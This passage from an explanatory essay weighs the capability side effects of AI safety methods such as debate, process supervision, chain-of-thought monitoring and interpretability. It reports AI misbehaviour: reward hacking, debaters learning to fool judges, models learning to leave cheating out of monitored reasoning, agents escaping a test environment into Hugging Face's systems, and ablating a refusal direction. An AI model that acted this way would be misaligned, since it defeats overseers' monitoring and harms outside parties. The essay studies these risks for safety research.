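A language model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered much of the accuracy the judge had lost by not seeing it. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model predicted the judge would like best. This made judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. The debate result is encouraging because it suggests that some pressure to please the judge can make judges more accurate when a rival can object. But choosing the best of 16 arguments applies much less pressure than reinforcement learning. Also, the debaters' only advantage over the judge was having read the story, while a more capable AI system might use reasoning that the judge couldn't follow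 at all.

Debate doesn't always help judges. An early experiment found no significant improvement, but *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which used questions from the same collection, found that debate did help. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the researchers attributed the difference to longer debates, judges who could ask questions, and judges who could not see any of the story. Another known problem is the obfuscated argument, in which a debater defending a wrong answer can build a case so long and complicated that the honest debater has no short way to show what is wrong with it.

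Human judges are slow and expensive, so training at scale would need AI models to do most of the judging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that using AI judges may lose much of the benefit of debate.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Debate improves the supervisor's judgement. Burns and colleagues instead took poor judgement as given and asked how much a capable model could learn from it. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the future AI system.

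They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained the large model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. They called their measure of success the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling score − supervisor's score)

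The student is the large model trained on the weak labels, and the ceiling is a copy of that model trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, would have a PGR of zero.

The researchers tested this on 22 sets of language tasks, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. The researchers also changed the training objective to reward the student for keeping its own predictions when they differed from the labels. This helped most when the gap between supervisor and student was large. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the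 median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the two models were closer in size.

The students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting people's preferences. This result is the most relevant of the three to oversight, because RLHF relies on reward models that make these predictions. Burns and colleagues took it as evidence that ordinary RLHF will probably not scale well to systems more capable than people. Real systems could also be harder to supervise than the experiment suggests. The large models had already learned from text by people who could do these tasks well, and no such text will exist for tasks that no person can do.

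The safety purpose of this work is to get a model to behave honestly and carefully when its supervisors can't check everything. But PGR counts any recovered ability, so a higher PGR in chess just means better chess. The paper's subtitle, *Eliciting Strong Capabilities With Weak Supervision*, would also suit a capabilities paper. The capability gain is easy to overstate, however, because developers who already have correct answers can train on them and reach the ceiling directly. Weak-to-strong methods become commercially useful where correct answers are unavailable, which is also where they are useful for safety.

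*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical bounds on the student's errors and traces the main limits of the approach to the quality of the supervisor and the choice of training objective. It also warns that a student trained for too long learns the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues had seen this happen. The PGR on language tasks was 15 percentage points higher when they stopped training at the best moment than when they trained to the end, but they could identify that moment only by looking at the correct answers. People supervising a system on tasks they can't judge would not have those answers, so they could not decide when to stop this way.

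### Critics and written principles

A critic is a model that points out faults in another model's work so that a person can judge it better. OpenAI's CriticGPT did this for code. It was also useful outside code review. Ngo cites the hundreds of errors it found in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless". Fixing those errors improves the training data whether the aim is a safer chatbot or a more accurate one.

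*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research which found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics. Oversight can keep up only if models' skill as critics grows at least as fast as the difficulty of criticising their answers. A company that wanted its critics to keep up would therefore have a reason to train more capable models.

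Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, trains a model with much less human feedback. Developers write a list of principles, the constitution, for the model to follow. The model answers a prompt, criticises its own answer against a principle and writes a revised version, and the developers fine-tune it on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replace human rankings in reinforcement learning. This stage is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Burns and colleagues note that the method still began with a round of RLHF.

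Constitutional AI reduces the development tax, because writing a page of principles costs less than paying people to compare thousands of answers. This makes it an attractive safety method, but the principles don't have to be about harm. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* says that the method has helped with safety and asks what it would take to extend it to the quality of answers. Developers could also use it to make a system obey a government. In the interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether someone could add a rule against contradicting Mao Zedong Thought, and Christiano agreed that alignment techniques work for almost any goal.

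### Training on the judge's verdicts

Researchers have recently begun to use debate to generate rewards for models that are learning to reason. The judge acts as a verifier, a model that checks answers and determines the reward. These experiments are the most direct test of whether better oversight leads to more capable systems.

The results so far support a modest version of the claim. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarises 2026 work in which reinforcement learning with a weaker model as judge made the debaters more accurate at mathematical reasoning, but they also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* studies reward quality by comparing the labels a weak judge gives after a debate with those it gives after a consultancy or after seeing only the answer.

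*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares debate with ordinary RLAIF, again using a judge weaker than the model in training. Debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing the task properly. This reduction is a clear safety benefit, but the researchers think debaters will learn to fool the judge unless the training restricts what they can do. Debaters also learned to point out a mistake much more easily than they learned to convince the judge of the correct solution after the other debater had given a flawed one.

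Debate was a less attractive way to improve a model's mathematics. It took more training steps to reach its best accuracy, made the software more complicated, and levelled off below the accuracy that models reach when a program checks their answers. A developer who only wanted better mathematics would use the program. Debate would have to be commercially useful on tasks where no program can check the answer, such as value judgements, and the researchers warn that results may differ on those tasks. The experiments show that an oversight signal can improve a model's abilities, but they don't yet show that it works better than the methods developers already have.

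### Where the argument fails

Some oversight methods only detect or block bad behaviour, while others train the model to avoid it. Hubinger proposes two versions of imitative amplification that differ in this way. In one, a person working with an earlier version of the model inspects each new version for signs of deception or other catastrophic behaviour, and developers can discard a model that fails and try again. In the other, developers train the model to reduce the inspector's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

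An inspection that ends in a yes or no provides very little training signal. If developers trained ten models and kept the one that passed, the inspection would have contributed about three bits (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3), while RLHF draws on many thousands of comparisons. Such an inspection can prevent a disaster without doing much to increase the capabilities developers can train into models. It can still increase the use of AI, because a bank that refuses to run an unmonitored agent may be willing to run a monitored one.

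But this way of avoiding capability gains may somewhat reduce safety. Discussing a different proposal, Hubinger doubted that checks on a finished model would catch one that was actively trying to deceive its inspectors. He thought developers would probably need to build the checks into training to prevent deception from developing. That would make the method more protective if it worked, but it would also provide a richer training signal.

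Developers can also choose not to train on a detailed signal they have. The OpenAI team that built a code reviewer treats reviewing code for programmers and providing rewards as separate tasks. A company could go further and forbid any use of an oversight tool's output in training, which would also stop the model from learning to fool the tool. Whether the tool led to a capability gain would then depend on whether the company kept to its rule, even if training on the critiques would give it a better product.

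The argument also depends on developers being free to reject an expensive method. Leike says that companies in a highly competitive market can't afford a significant alignment tax unless someone enforces the same standards on everyone. With such enforcement, every developer could end up using a method that doubled the cost of each answer, and they would use it because of the rule rather than for any capability gain. The rule would have to cover all the serious competitors because, as Christiano noted, a country that held back its own industry would risk being overtaken by a less cautious one.

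Some uses can bear a high tax even without a rule. If a company uses AI to do alignment research internally, the system doesn't have to compete for customers. In Leike's example, the computing for this research costs 1% of what it takes to develop the next AI system. A tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%, which a company might well accept. He thought taxes of ten or even a hundred times could be tolerable in some cases. Delay would still matter, because alignment research is not much use if it arrives after the system it was meant for.

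The argument is therefore strongest for methods that provide a detailed training signal and must compete for customers in an unregulated market. Debate and Constitutional AI fit that description if developers use them in training, but a compulsory inspection before release does not.

### Faster adoption or a smaller lead

For people who want safety methods in wide use, the overlap with capabilities is an advantage. Even companies with no interest in safety will adopt a method with a negative tax, so it spreads without a law or a treaty. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* argues that alignment researchers have more impact if their work goes into the leading models, and that capabilities researchers benefit because alignment work can make it possible to launch a product.

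Leike uses DALL·E 2 to illustrate how a positive tax can limit a method's adoption. OpenAI released the image generator with cautious safeguards that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer safeguards, and more people adopted them. Leike warns that the products differed in other ways too, so the safeguards may not have been the cause. If they were, OpenAI's caution protected fewer people than a method with a lower tax would have.

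The opposing argument is that the capability gain uses up the time the safety gain was supposed to provide. In his interview with Patel, Christiano accepted much of this. He said that getting AI systems to do what people want is part of making the technology work, so progress on it also contributes to AI's other harms. Without alignment research, AI systems would be less reliable and less useful, which would leave a larger buffer between society and their misuse. Christiano thought this was one of the least efficient ways to keep a buffer, and that limiting computing power or the AI systems themselves would be much better. Overall, he thought alignment work significantly reduces the risk of an AI takeover before it speeds up AI by a year, though he did not offer a measurement.

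Christiano also argued that if the only reason to slow AI down were to allow more time for alignment research, then alignment research could never do more harm than good. This is true of the field as a whole, because extra time is worth nothing if nobody uses it, but it isn't true of every project. A project might do the equivalent of two months of the field's alignment work but bring powerful AI forward by three months. The field would then end up a month of work behind, even if alignment research were the only reason to want more time.

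A method's safety benefit is more likely to justify its capability gain if the method keeps working as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 study of oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in strength between overseer and system, but every method succeeded less often as the system grew stronger. Developers who use such a method to train more capable systems could find that it no longer protects people from later ones.

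## Supervising a model's reasoning

Debate and critics help people judge a model's output, and people can also examine how the model reached it. Current language models usually work through hard problems in writing before answering. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought.

"Supervising the reasoning" can mean two different activities. In process supervision, developers grade the reasoning steps and use the grades to improve the model's answers. In chain-of-thought monitoring, people or other models read the reasoning to look for misbehaviour, and nobody trains the model on what they find. Both are arguably safety work, but process supervision can make chain-of-thought monitoring less reliable.

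### Grading steps or grading answers

Outcome supervision gives a model feedback only on its final answer, so the model can earn a reward for reasoning that makes no sense. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem that asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained on final answers correctly gave 12, but its working included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

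A nonsensical reasoning step matters more when the model can act on the world. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction might learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The main safety argument for process supervision is that when people rate each action on its merits, the assistant earns nothing extra by changing their later preferences.

The DeepMind experiments used a model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The researchers counted wrong final answers and had people check the reasoning behind right answers for mistakes. For outcome supervision, they had the model write many solutions and fine-tuned it on those that reached the right answer. For process supervision, they fine-tuned it on step-by-step solutions written by people.

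They also trained two kinds of reward model. An outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer. A process-supervised reward model (PRM) learns from human labels to predict whether the steps so far are correct. At test time they sampled 96 solutions to each problem from the model and chose among them by majority vote or with a reward model.

| Training | Chosen by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty working |
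|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models trained on final answers solved nearly as many problems as models trained on full solutions, with at most a few words of human labelling per problem instead of hundreds. Process supervision mainly made the models' reasoning sounder. These results make it look like safety research that adds only a little to capabilities.

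However, the ORM reduced faulty working about as well as the PRM, even though nobody labelled individual steps for it. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than calculating the answer itself. They warn that this may not hold in other fields, where bad reasoning can more easily lead to a highly rated result. The figures for faulty working are also noisy. The 3.4% would be 0% if both human raters had to agree on each mistake, and 6.8% if one rater was enough.

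Sounder reasoning also had a practical benefit. When the researchers let a system with a PRM decline the 30% of questions it was least sure about, its error rate on the questions it answered fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

### A reward model for choosing solutions

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tried process supervision at OpenAI with harder problems. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a difficult mathematics benchmark, with one step on each line. Human labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, and nearly always stopped at the first mistake. The training set had about 800,000 step labels, roughly 80 times as many as DeepMind had collected.

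The researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current reward model rated highly, because the model had certainly missed something in them. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

The finished PRM estimates the probability that each step is correct. The score for a whole solution is the product of these probabilities:

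score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A solution with ten steps, each given a probability of 0.98, scores about 0.82. If the PRM gives one of those steps 0.30 instead, the score drops to 0.25, so a single doubtful step can be enough to rule out a solution. To answer a question, the system generates many solutions and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N search.

This system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. The PRM beat both an ORM and majority voting at every number of candidate solutions, and its lead grew as that number increased. The researchers also tested the three methods on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each. The PRM chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. On the calculus, chemistry and physics exams, the ORM did worse than majority voting.

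The two reward models had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. They used their large PRM in place of human labellers and trained the small reward models on the same solutions. Process supervision still did better at every amount of data. They think this is because it shows where a solution went wrong. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error, so learning only that an attempt failed is not very informative. They attribute the nearly equal results in DeepMind's work to the small number of step labels, since a few step labels can be worth about as much as many answer labels.

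They concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, which they hoped would lead other developers to adopt it.

The experiments behind that claim measured only accuracy in mathematics, while the case that process supervision is safer rested on argument and earlier work. The researchers also deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the model that wrote the solutions never learned from the process reward model (PRM). They showed that step labels produce a reward model that is better at evaluating finished solutions. They did not test whether a model trained on such a reward model's scores would be safer, or even better at mathematics.

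### Training on answers a program can check

Most later reasoning models were trained by rewarding final answers instead of grading each step. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described one such model, R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. A program compared its mathematics answers with the correct ones and ran tests on its code. A small additional reward covered the format of the output.

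The training algorithm has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. An attempt with reward r gets the score

(r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and 4 are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes everything in the right attempts more likely, including any useless or mistaken steps, and everything in the wrong attempts less likely. This is a crude way to assign credit, but a computer can repeat it over a huge number of attempts without anyone being paid to read them.

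R1-Zero's accuracy on a competition for strong American high-school students rose from about 16% to over 70% during training. DeepSeek had also tried process reward models (PRMs) but gave up on them because it was hard to define a step outside neat mathematical solutions and hard to tell whether a given step was correct. The model could also exploit a PRM, and retraining the PRM took more computing. DeepSeek still thought PRMs were good at ranking finished answers, the task Lightman and colleagues had tested them on.

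The dominance of this method today undercuts the hope that process supervision would spread because of its negative alignment tax. The size of an alignment tax depends on which alternative a method is compared with. Step labels work better than answer labels for training a judge, but the alternative that mattered commercially was scoring with a program, which needs no judge. Uesato and colleagues more or less anticipated this when they recommended outcome supervision where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process supervision otherwise.

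Process supervision could be useful where no program can check the result, but it needs people who understand the steps. Uesato and colleagues point out that a computer can optimise a chip's layout using measurements of its power consumption and area, while grading each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge.

Outcome training also made the reasoning harder to read. R1-Zero mixed languages in its chain of thought, so DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language when it trained the full R1 model. This slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can follow. Anyone who wants to monitor a model also needs its reasoning to be readable.

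### Reading the reasoning

By 2025 many safety researchers saw the chain of thought as valuable evidence of what a model was doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) called it a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. About 40 people signed this position paper, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Two of them, Geoffrey Irving and Bowen Baker, had worked on the process supervision experiments at DeepMind and OpenAI respectively.

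Supervising a model's reasoning is possible because models happen to do much of their difficult thinking in ordinary language. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn that changes in training or model design could end this. The written reasoning may also be incomplete. Uesato and colleagues had already pointed out that most of a model's computation happens inside the network, so the text need not describe how the model reached its answer.

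Emmons and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measure the text's legibility, meaning whether a person can follow the reasoning, and its coverage, meaning whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. They had a language model grade both on difficult benchmarks, and several leading models did well. These tests cover ordinary behaviour, and the researchers recommend separate tests for models trying to avoid detection.

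OpenAI measures monitorability, which is closer to the purpose of monitoring. It defines this as how well a monitor can predict relevant facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it has cheated. The main score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work.

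OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, reported mostly reassuring results. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to reduce monitorability much overall. But on some tasks that needed little reasoning, the chain of thought became shorter during training and monitorability fell.

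The same work found that a smaller model reasoning for longer can match a larger one reasoning briefly, and is easier to monitor. But the smaller model uses more computing for each answer, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The monitor needs computing too. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's expanded monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the cost of running the models it monitors.

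This spending gives OpenAI useful warnings. In July 2026 its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face. In September the system flagged a live escape to the internet within 15 minutes. It also examines the model's internal activity and tool use, so these results don't show how much the written reasoning contributed.

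### Why training on the reasoning can spoil it

If a monitor can detect plans to cheat, developers could also use it in training and penalise the model for each plan it finds. But the penalty depends only on what the model wrote, so training can reduce it either by stopping the model from planning to cheat or by teaching it to leave such plans unwritten.

Suppose a model cheats on 10% of its tasks and mentions the cheating in its reasoning 90% of the time, so a monitor reading that reasoning flags 9% of tasks. After training that penalizes flagged tasks, the monitor flags only 1%. The model may now cheat on about 1.1% of tasks and mention it as often as before, or it may still cheat on 10% and mention it only 10% of the time. Both outcomes earn the same reward from the monitor and produce the same flag rate, so the developers can no longer use the monitor to tell how often the model cheats.

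A model can learn to hide a problem in its reasoning without intending to deceive. Training favours whatever text earns a higher reward, and text that hides the problem can earn as much as text from a model without the problem. Process supervision could have a weaker version of this effect, because it rewards reasoning for looking sensible. Some of the improvement may be in the reasoning and some only in how it reads.

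A laboratory that wants to keep a model's reasoning informative therefore has to give up the kind of detailed feedback that worked well for Lightman and colleagues.

OpenAI recommends this restraint in guidelines for reinforcement learning that it published on September 29, 2026. It advises that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. It still calls for graders to penalise models that try to exploit their test environments. Penalising an agent's intermediate actions is process supervision in Uesato and colleagues' broad sense, but it does not supervise the reasoning.

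Developers can break this rule by accident. In 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that graders had unintentionally had access to the reasoning in some of the training for recent models. It presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. So the risk from grading the reasoning depends on how strong the training pressure is, and a limited accident doesn't necessarily make a model's reasoning useless for monitoring.

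### Monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

Avoiding direct grading of a model's reasoning may not be enough to keep it monitorable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct grading of the reasoning caused the change.

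Most of the decrease came from shorter reasoning. Astra left out the evidence a monitor needed more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it more often wrote almost nothing. Most of the gap closed when the researchers compared longer chains of thought of equal length, but it remained in two tests. One was about destructive actions. The other used health questions, and in it a change to the prompt influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a different plausible justification.

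Astra's actions, however, were easier to interpret than Sol's. A monitor given only the model's actions scored higher on Astra than on Sol. But a monitor given everything, which is the kind OpenAI uses in practice, generally scored lower on Astra.

OpenAI also tests whether a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase letters. A model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it either, so a low score is good news. OpenAI described this limitation as reassuring earlier in 2026, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens (short chunks of text), GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why.

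The increase coincided with a better ability to solve problems without written reasoning, which may explain it. Evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. If this ability is the cause, ordinary progress in capabilities can reduce monitorability even when nobody trains on the reasoning, because a more capable model needs to write less down. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer a version of Astra with its reasoning switched off.

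OpenAI released Astra because its other tests suggested that the model was better behaved. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. These flags came from a monitor, so a model that is harder to monitor could receive fewer of them without behaving better. The improvement is probably at least partly real, because OpenAI's examples are mostly visible actions, such as using a password without permission, and Astra's actions were easier to monitor than Sol's. But the more a company relies on a model's good behaviour, the more it needs an independent way to check that behaviour.

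OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes preserving the ability to monitor reasoning as a core goal of the company's research. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that OpenAI evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes an agreement under which staff from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, will work inside OpenAI for four months. Two of the claims they will assess are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

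### Which activity is safety research?

Monitoring is more clearly safety work, as long as its results aren't used in the reward. It can make agents easier to sell, but it gives the monitored model no new abilities. It also uses compute, and a lab that keeps the reasoning readable gives up training methods that might improve performance.

Process supervision has a weaker claim to being safety work. Its best-documented benefit at scale was more accurate mathematics, and a company with no interest in safety could have adopted it for that reason alone. When DeepSeek found a cheaper way to get accurate answers, the safety argument was not enough to keep process supervision in use. The claim would be stronger for tasks where a system can get a good result by bad means, but the mathematics experiments could not test this well because bad reasoning in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer.

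A model that scores each step of another model's reasoning for signs of cheating can serve both safety and capabilities, so its label depends partly on how the scores are used. If a high score alerts an engineer, the grader is a safeguard. If developers use the scores to discard bad solutions, they improve the output without changing the model that wrote it. If they include the scores in the reward, they are doing process supervision, and the training may remove the evidence of cheating that the engineer relies on.

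Laboratories can hardly avoid a middle case, in which they use what they read in a model's reasoning to change its training. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI has said that reading chains of thought helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour. An engineer who finds a model planning to cheat can fix the faulty test that rewarded cheating, which puts no direct pressure on what the model writes. But if a laboratory keeps adjusting its training until the reasoning looks clean, it is selecting for clean-looking reasoning, even if no grader ever saw that reasoning.

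## Interpretability research

Interpretability researchers study the computation inside a network, including any that the model's written reasoning leaves out. They hope to learn whether a model is lying, or has a goal its developers didn't intend, without relying on what it writes. Someone who understood a network that well could probably also build a better one, and by 2023 safety researchers were arguing about whether to publish their interpretability findings.

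### Reading and changing activations

As a model processes text, each layer turns each token into a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations that match something a person can name, such as a falsehood or a line of French. They also look for circuits, which are groups of connected parts of the network that carry out a computation together. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out the circuits in enough detail to recover something like the network's source code.

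Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, start from the concept instead. To find honesty in a model, they give it tasks that require honesty and matching tasks that don't, record the activations, and fit a simple linear model to the difference. The result is a direction, v, meaning a particular combination of the numbers. If v has length 1 and h stands for the activations, researchers can do three things with it:

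reading: h · v

steering: h + αv

ablation: h − (h · v)v

Suppose there are only two activations, (3, 4), and the honesty direction is (1, 0). The reading is 3. Steering with α = 2 changes the activations to (5, 4), and ablation, which removes the feature, changes them to (0, 4). Real models have thousands of activations in each layer, and a feature is usually spread over many of them.

Interpretability research could raise capabilities by helping researchers design better architectures, improve training data or rewards, or steer a model to use skills it would otherwise leave unused. The best-known example concerns architecture.

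### From induction heads to H3

Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which use units called attention heads to compare each token with earlier ones. If a story introduces Anna Kowalski and later mentions "Anna", a type of attention head called an induction head finds the first "Anna", identifies what followed it, and makes "Kowalski" more likely to come next. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt.

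Attention is expensive, because doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A state space model avoids this by keeping a running summary, x, and updating it with each new token, u:

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

The model learns the values of A and B during training. The computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, but in 2022 these models were still clearly worse than Transformers at language.

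*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two small puzzles to find out why. In the induction puzzle, the model has to recall which token followed a special marker. In associative recall, it is given a list of pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a" again, and should answer "2". The paper cites the Anthropic work as the reason to think these puzzles matter for language.

Existing state space models did badly, so the researchers designed a layer, H3, with the abilities that seemed to be missing. One state space model inside it stores the last few tokens, which lets the layer detect that "2" came straight after "a". A second stores the "2" for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, the layer multiplies the stored value by a signal that matches it to the current token to retrieve the answer, "2".

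| Model | Induction puzzle | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| GSS (state space) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

The puzzle scores are for tiny two-layer models, and guessing would score 5% and 25%. The last column is for models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better. H3 closed nearly nine-tenths of the gap between GSS and the Transformer. The puzzles are an imperfect guide to language, since S4D beat GSS on both but did worse on real text.

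A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest reached a perplexity of 19.6, better than the Transformer. A similar hybrid made with GSS reached 19.8, so most of the advantage came from mixing attention with another kind of layer, and only 0.2 points came from using H3, the layer that the puzzles had inspired.

The largest hybrid had 2.7 billion parameters and slightly outperformed a Transformer of the same size. A smaller one, given long prompts, wrote text 2.4 times as fast as a comparable Transformer. The speed comes from the running summary, which state space models had before H3. The induction work helped make this faster kind of model accurate enough to be interesting.

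The induction work deserves only part of that credit. Associative recall goes back to a 2016 paper, and Fu and colleagues loosely based the layer on linear attention, an existing form of attention that needs less compute. The induction work mainly gave them a reason to think these were the right abilities to aim for.

The borrowed explanation was also quite rough. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a test of a similar explanation on a small model. That explanation accounted for only 35% of the model's loss (its prediction error), while a more general version accounted for 89%. A rough explanation was enough to suggest a better layer, but ruling out deception would require a much more complete one. If that pattern is common, interpretability will tend to be useful for capabilities before it is useful for the hardest safety problems.

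*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) presents H3 as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. Its author did not expect H3, or a successor called Hyena whose paper also credited the induction work, to make powerful AI arrive much sooner. The alignment researcher Lawrence Chan replied that, as far as he knew, no advance credited to interpretability had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. He added that this was weak evidence of safety, because so few capability advances last that each case provides little evidence, and one that did last could have a very large effect.

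Since Chan wrote that in 2023, Mamba, a better-known state space model, has built on H3's design, and some companies have released models that combine Mamba layers with attention. The developers of the strongest closed models publish little about their architectures, so outsiders can't tell whether any of this influenced those models. H3 is good evidence that interpretability can inspire a better architecture, but there is no public evidence that it made much difference to frontier models.

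In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts defines the field more broadly. He includes informal studies of odd patterns in how models distribute their attention, which he credits with numerous fundamental improvements. The capability gains are larger under this definition, but people who were already trying to improve models did much of the work, so it is weaker evidence about the side effects of safety research.

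### Steering for honesty and for skill

Zou and colleagues also made models more honest and tested them on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Their method used no labelled answers. It raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points compared with simply asking the questions, and it beat all previous methods.

The method gives a model no new facts, so the model must already have contained the information behind the extra correct answers. Zou and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models often represent the true answer internally when they give a false one. The gain therefore comes from elicitation. It could still be a safety gain, because a model that repeats a popular falsehood despite containing the correct answer is misleading its user. A way to stop that would be even more valuable in a model that misled people on purpose.

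But TruthfulQA measures whether answers are true. An honest model says what it takes to be true, and it can be wrong. A company selling a question-answering service would want those 18 points even if it had never thought about deception, and truthfulness scores may partly track general capability anyway. To show a safety gain more directly, researchers would need cases where they know separately what the model takes to be true, and would then check whether it lies less often. The score alone can't distinguish a less deceptive model from one that is better at retrieving facts. (The paper includes the researchers' own assessment of how it balances safety and capabilities.)

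Steering can also remove good behaviour. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) cites the finding that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request. Anyone with access to a model's internals can ablate that direction, and the model will then help with requests it was trained to refuse. This makes the model's existing capabilities available for misuse without making it more capable.

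*Defining alignment research* lists steering among the ways interpretability could extract more capable behaviour, and a project that DeepMind's team supervised comes close to demonstrating this. The researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two made similar predictions for most of the text but differed sharply at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model continued fairly well from there. It seemed to have the skill already but not to apply it at the right moments.

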